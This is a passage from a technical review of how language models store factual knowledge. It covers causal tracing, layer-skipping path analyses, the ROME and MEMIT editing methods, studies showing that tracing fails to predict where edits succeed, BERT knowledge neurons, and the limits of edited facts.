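If a layer stores a fact, tracing should point to about the same layer however the prompt expresses that fact. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tried this in GPT-2 XL as a demonstration of their software for exploring models. For the Eiffel Tower, the layer with the strongest effect changed with the wording:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
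| *The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of* | 16 |
| *You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of* | 12 |
| *The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in* | 20 |

For the Space Needle, causal tracing pointed to layer 18 with one wording and to layer 14 with two others. Benz and colleagues report similar patterns for other facts, but present these as individual cases that need systematic study. They suggest that causal tracing may not be able to locate a fact in a single layer.

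Layers 12 to 20 are within the middle of a 48-layer network, so these cases don't contradict the early site. The peak can also move several layers without much changing in the model. If the indirect effects at layers 12 to 20 are nearly equal, a small difference in wording or random noise can determine which is highest. Tracing one wording many times with new noise would show how much of the movement comes from the wording. Whatever the cause, a single trace is a poor basis for choosing one layer to edit. Even the averages may not predict where editing works.

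### Several layers and more than one path

The most direct test of whether one layer retrieves a fact is to remove layers until the answer disappears. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) did this for the layers that process the subject in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that it had answered correctly with a single token.

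One of their examples is *The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is*, which should continue with *German*. They first found the layer after which the model could stop processing the subject. To do this, they took the hidden states for *Angela Merkel* after a given layer and reused them in all later layers. The search ended at the earliest layer where the model still answered *German*. Counting from layer 0, this layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

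Hochman and colleagues next looked for layers that the subject could skip. They ran the model on a similar prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. At each layer they wanted to skip, they inserted the states for *Bill Gates*, and they passed the states for *Angela Merkel* directly from one chosen layer to the next. If the model still answered *German*, it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. In the example, the starting vectors could go straight to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and the result from layer 4 could go straight to layer 8. The search always made the longest jump that preserved the answer, and they call the layers it kept a minimal path.

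They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end early. This produced a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages for both kinds of path. Path length includes the starting vector.

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
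| Length of the path | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The great majority of facts needed more than one layer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is spread over many layers, and they call the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

The claim in the paper's title that retrieval is non-contiguous holds much better for Qwen than for Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skip at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% do. The other two thirds of Llama's primary paths are unbroken runs of layers from the bottom of the network. On average, a primary path in Llama includes 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers.

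A layer can also be necessary without storing any part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that some layers on a path may only convert the subject's state into a form another layer can use. Combining the parts of a name is probably one such step, since 1,972 of the 2,000 Llama prompts have subjects of more than one token. Their method also treats each layer as a unit, so it doesn't separate attention from the MLP sublayer. Still, the need for several layers is consistent with the tracing of GPT-2 XL, where restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect.

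Further tests show that the model sometimes needs the subject's earlier states as well as the one at the end of the path. When the researchers replaced the subject's state at the end of the path and in all later layers with the other person's, the model lost the answer in over 99% of primary paths. But when they supplied only that final state to the later layers and removed the earlier ones, Llama still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Other tokens in the prompt presumably used the intermediate states. In half of Llama's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later tokens before the path was complete. In about 15% of all paths, this was already necessary at layer 0, before the model could have retrieved the fact. The three-stage account, in which the subject's last token collects the facts and attention then reads them,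 seems too simple for such prompts.

The alternative paths need a more cautious reading. Any path that differs from the primary one counts as an alternative, so the two may share layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer, which suggests that different layers can do similar work. The depth of the alternatives also depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received the subject's own earlier states instead of another person's, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, while the primary paths hardly changed.

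The search was also not exhaustive, so there may be more paths than it found. But every alternative appeared only after the researchers rerouted the subject's states. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers to process the subject in a normal run or whether they are a leftover from training. The 80% figure therefore describes what the weights can do when the usual route changes, not how often the model recalls a fact in two ways at once.

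## Editing facts as a test of where they are stored

Causal tracing identifies hidden states that carry a fact, but not the weights that store it. Researchers try to locate those weights by editing the model. If changing certain weights makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they infer that those weights stored its location.

### ROME's change to one matrix

Meng and colleagues used this inference to test their tracing results. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second matrix *W* of one MLP sublayer. Geva and colleagues had described each neuron as having its own key and value, but in ROME the whole list of activations that *W* receives is a single key *k*, and the output *Wk* is its value.

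An edit takes three steps. The first is to choose a key $k_*$ for the subject. The researchers use the model to generate 50 short random texts, add *Eiffel Tower* to the end of each, record the activations at the name's last token, and average them to get $k_*$.

The second step is to search, without changing any weights, for a value $v_*$, an output vector that makes the model predict *Rome* after *The Eiffel Tower is located in*. A penalty discourages vectors that alter the predictions after *Eiffel Tower is a*, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

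The third step changes *W* so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, measures how strongly the keys in ordinary text point in each direction. If *W* was already the best fit for its existing keys and values, the new matrix produces $v_*$ exactly while adding the least total squared error on those existing pairs.

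Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, and *W* leaves every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1,1), so its current value is also (1,1), and the new value should be (1,6). Existing keys use the first direction more than the second, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25. The missing part of the value is (0,5), so Λ is (0,5) / 1.25 = (0,4), and the update is:

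$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1,1) now gives (1,6), as required. The common key (1,0) gives (1,1) instead of (1,0), a change of 1. The rare key (0,1) gives (0,5) instead of (0,1), a change of 4. Without *C*, both would have changed by 2.5.

The formula has no term for the old answer, Paris. The value $v_*$ is whatever vector the later layers turn into *Rome*, and the update works for any nonzero key, whether or not *W* helped produce the old answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the matrix can store such a link, but not that it stored the original one.

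### New answers, rewordings and neighbouring facts

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as *Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine* (he was a physicist). Each statement comes with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects, for which the original answer is also correct and should not change. The first two scores below are the percentages of edited prompts and of rewordings for which the new answer is more probable than the true one. The third is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable.

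| Model and method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three scores. Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to rewordings. However, the scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so an edit counts as successful if *medicine* is more probable than *physics*, even if the model would output something else.

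The text that edited models wrote gives a better idea of what changed. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and that he worked with a fellow physician. The edit clearly affected more than one sentence, but the model supported the new profession with invented details. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

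Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, inside the early site that causal tracing had found. They took this match to confirm that the MLP sublayers there store the facts. But both results are averages across facts, and both could peak in the middle layers even if tracing an individual fact were no help in choosing where to edit it.

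### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once. Causal tracing of GPT-J had pointed to a range of MLP sublayers, so MEMIT edits every MLP sublayer from layer 3 to layer 8.

It first searches for a hidden state *z* at the last of these layers, *L*, that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer *l*, it changes the weights so that the sublayer adds this share of what is still missing:

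$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

Here $h^L$ is the current hidden state at layer *L*, which MEMIT recomputes after every change. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the difference, and layer 4 supplies one fifth of the remaining five sixths, which is again one sixth of the total, so all six layers contribute about equally. ROME makes each new link hold exactly, whereas MEMIT computes the best compromise between all the new links and the old ones.

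After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the rewordings. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures. With only a few edits, ROME worked slightly better than MEMIT on rewordings. MEMIT is still a standard method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact before editing it.

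*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J repeatedly, so that each edit built on the previous ones. The model got steadily worse at recalling neighbouring facts and lost some earlier edits, though ROME caused it to lose almost three times as many. The paper conjectures that facts are stored in several layers and that changing only one makes the model less stable. Smaller changes to each matrix could explain MEMIT's advantage just as well. MEMIT spreads each change evenly over several layers because earlier research had found small changes to be more robust. Its success doesn't show that the old facts were spread evenly over the same layers.

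### Tracing results do not predict where edits work

If editing works by changing a fact where it is stored, an edit should succeed most easily at the layers where tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time.

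The rewrite score measures edit success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. The tracing effect is the fraction of the correct answer's lost probability that comes back after restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP sublayers. The study used the largest effect at any token position.

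At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effect well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, such as at layers 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them at layer 6.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

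ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, where ROME works badly, so most of the variation in this score must come from the last layer. When nearly every edit succeeds, neither tracing nor any other measure has much variation to predict. The score for rewordings varied more. Layer alone explained 27.9% of that variation, and adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 30.3%. The relationship between the tracing effect and the average of all three scores was somewhat negative at most layers. The main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the near-perfect rewrite scores.

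Those near-perfect scores also weaken the inference from where an edit works to where a fact is stored, because that inference requires similar edits elsewhere to work much less well. Measured by the rewrite score, ROME worked about equally well at almost every layer tested.

### Other kinds of edit

Tracing restores a correct answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one, and this difference alone might explain why their results are unrelated. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some of which are more like tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table gives the percentage of variation in the rewrite score that the layer explains, and how much more the tracing effect explains. The example prompt is *Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in*.

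| Aim of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict *Sweden* (the original problem) | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Predict what the model answers when the subject is noisy | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Make *Spain* less probable | 85.7 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Make *Spain* more probable | 88.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
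| Predict *Spain* even though the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

The third row is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most with erasing it. Tracing was most useful in the last row, but even there it added only 3.2 percentage points. In that row the edit, like tracing itself, has to restore the right answer despite the noise added to the subject.

The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a tracing method that sets outputs to zero instead of restoring them. All the tests used short English prompts, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters. Given this finding, researchers can try many layers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) did so partly for this reason.

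### Why tracing and editing disagree

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing finds where a change has the most effect on the output. If so, tracing results can be correct without being a guide to editing. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with identifying the right token, because ROME works best on average at the subject's last token.

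Hase and colleagues also propose that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers, because one strong addition to the hidden state may outweigh what five or ten other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because a layer depends on receiving the right input from the layers before it. They cite a 2021 study of BERT to show that arbitrary swaps of layers do great damage, while Meng and colleagues cite the same study to show that layers can change places with little effect. Both could be right if only some swaps are harmless.

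A third possibility is that each fact is spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of it. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in the fewest layers. The tracing effect added only 0.2 percentage points for these facts. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because tracing may miss alternative routes like those Hochman and colleagues found by rerouting the subject's states.

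These explanations are compatible, and successful edits alone can't distinguish between them. It would be useful to remove a sublayer's contribution without writing a new answer. ROME's formula could do this if $v_*$ were an output with no information about location, instead of a vector chosen to produce *Rome*. If editing works at that layer by overriding the fact, the model should still answer *Paris* after the removal. If the fact is spread across layers, removing one layer's contribution should weaken the answer a little, and removing several should weaken it more. The erasure problem in the table doesn't test this, because an edit may make *Spain* less probable by actively suppressing the word.

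Researchers could also look for the old answer after an edit. If later MLP sublayers still promote *Paris* in a model that now outputs *Rome*, the edit has overridden the fact. Researchers could measure this with Chughtai and colleagues' method, which splits a word's score into contributions from each component.

The cleanest test would use facts that researchers had put in a known location. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on new facts using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. They placed these matrices in all the layers or only in a group of early, middle or late ones. Placing them in all the layers worked best, with 89.6% correct on direct and reworded questions. When the matrices were limited to one group, late layers worked best and early layers worked poorly.

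This is another mismatch with ROME, which edits the middle layers, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. A late layer may be a convenient place to learn a new answer because few later computations can interfere with it. The trained models would be useful for checking whether tracing measures storage. It doesn't if it points to the middle layers when a fact can only be in the late ones.

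### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in individual neurons inside the MLP sublayers. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 of these, or 36,864. For a prompt such as *The capital of Ireland is* followed by a mask, they scored every neuron at the masked position. If a neuron's normal value is $\bar{w}$, and *P*(*w*) is the probability of *Dublin* when the neuron has the value *w*, its score is:

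$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

The formula raises the neuron's value from zero to normal in small steps and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps. For each of about nine wordings of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. A neuron counted as a knowledge neuron if it passed for most of the wordings, initially 70%. This was meant to exclude neurons that respond only to one particular sentence.

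"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The paper adjusted its 70% threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five, so the number itself isn't a discovery. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of these neurons therefore seem to belong to a relation, or to its common answers, rather than to a single fact.

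Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and that doubling their values raised it by 31%. For comparison, they also changed neurons chosen by how active they were, which had almost no effect.

The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selects the neurons that reduce the answer's probability most when set to zero, and the experiment then sets them to zero. A neuron's score adds up the changes in that probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value, so it equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If *Dublin* has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. The drop does show that a few neurons can matter across several wordings. Doubling the neurons' values is a better test, because the score doesn't include values above normal.

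Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the value vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer and added eight times that of the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead. This shows that the chosen neurons are active when BERT answers the question, but the edit would work through any sufficiently active neuron near the output, whatever its value vector contained before. When Meng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL, the success rate on the edited prompt rose only from 22.2% to 28.7%.

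Erasing whole relations worked better. For place of birth, Dai and colleagues set the value vectors of the 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero. BERT's perplexity, which rises as the right answers become less probable, increased by 107% for places of birth and by 1% for other relations. For place of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. Neurons shared by many facts may help BERT produce an answer of the right kind, such as a city. Losing them would then harm every fact with that relation, even if the facts themselves were stored elsewhere.

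### Knowledge or patterns of word use

Dai and colleagues call these units knowledge neurons because they affect factual answers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applies the same method to grammatical agreement and argues that such neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. It treats ROME as a more elaborate version of the same thesis, which is that MLP sublayers store knowledge as keys and values.

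The argument is a sound objection to the name "knowledge neurons". The attribution score measures a neuron's effect on the probability of a chosen word, and it works the same way whether that word is *Dublin* or a plural verb. A search for neurons that promote the right verb form should find some, just as Finlayson and colleagues found neurons that influence agreement. Finding neurons with this method is therefore no evidence that they store facts in particular.

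Dai and colleagues' evidence from ordinary text doesn't settle the matter either. They used Bing to collect sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and masked the answer. In a second group of sentences, chosen for the subject alone, they masked a random word. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in the first group and 0.019 in the second. But a neuron that helps to predict *Dublin*, or just the name of a city, would show the same contrast.

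In one example, the neurons for Ireland's capital were most active in sentences that call Dublin "the capital and largest city" of Ireland, and much less active in one that calls it an iconic destination in Ireland, so they respond to more than the two names occurring together. But the sentences that activated them most share the word *capital*, and the neurons could be responding to that wording.

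MLP sublayers may still store facts, however. The same kind of component can hold both grammatical patterns and factual associations, and Geva and colleagues had already found keys for both superficial patterns and topics. Distinguishing knowledge from word use also requires a criterion, because *Ireland*, *capital* and *Dublin* regularly occurring together is also a pattern of word use. A reasonable criterion is whether the model uses the association in other contexts. If an edit changes what a model knows about the Eiffel Tower's location, it should also affect conclusions that depend on that location, not only sentences that resemble the edited one.

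### What follows from an edited fact

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and tell visitors to fly to Rome. RippleEdits, a set of tests from 2023, checks for such consequences. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* says RippleEdits concluded that edited models fail to capture these ripple effects. MQuAKE, also from 2023, uses questions that combine an edited fact with others, such as who is mayor of the city where the tower stands. The MQuAKE paper reported that edited models could repeat the new fact but mostly failed to answer these questions.

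Edits also tend to work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that *The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle* and *The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle* require separate edits. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) attributes this to the way ROME edits a left-to-right model. ROME attaches the new answer to a key for the subject, so a question that starts from the answer never activates that key.

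Guo and colleagues built an editor for LLaDA and Dream, the two masked diffusion models that Park and Jo had traced. It averages the key over several partly masked versions of a statement and adds a second link from the answer back to the subject. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. They report that published editors for left-to-right models gain less than three points on such questions. The reverse answer therefore seems to need its own link, at least with current methods.

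They also used QAEdit, a 2025 test in which models answer natural questions in their own words. After the edit, the two diffusion models gave at least partly correct answers to 32.5% and 44.6% of the questions they had previously answered wrongly. The same editor was at least 97.6% reliable on the edited statements. These figures don't apply to ROME or MEMIT, but they show that an editor can succeed much more often on the edited statement than in ordinary use.

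These failures suggest that an edit changes the link between a name and an answer without changing related links. A model may have learned separately that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that it is in France and that it is a sight to see on a trip to Paris. If so, there is no reason to expect that changing the first would change the others, even if the edit was in exactly the right place. Researchers treat a "fact" as a single unit for convenience, but the weights may not store it as one.

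Failures on implied facts can also come from the model's general limits. If an unedited model can't combine two facts it learned in training, it won't combine an edited fact with another one either. Unedited models are also known to struggle with reverse questions, so failures on them are weak evidence about ROME in particular. A fair comparison would give the unedited model the new location in its prompt and ask it the same questions. If that model answers with the mayor of Rome and the edited one answers with the mayor of Paris, the error comes from the edit.
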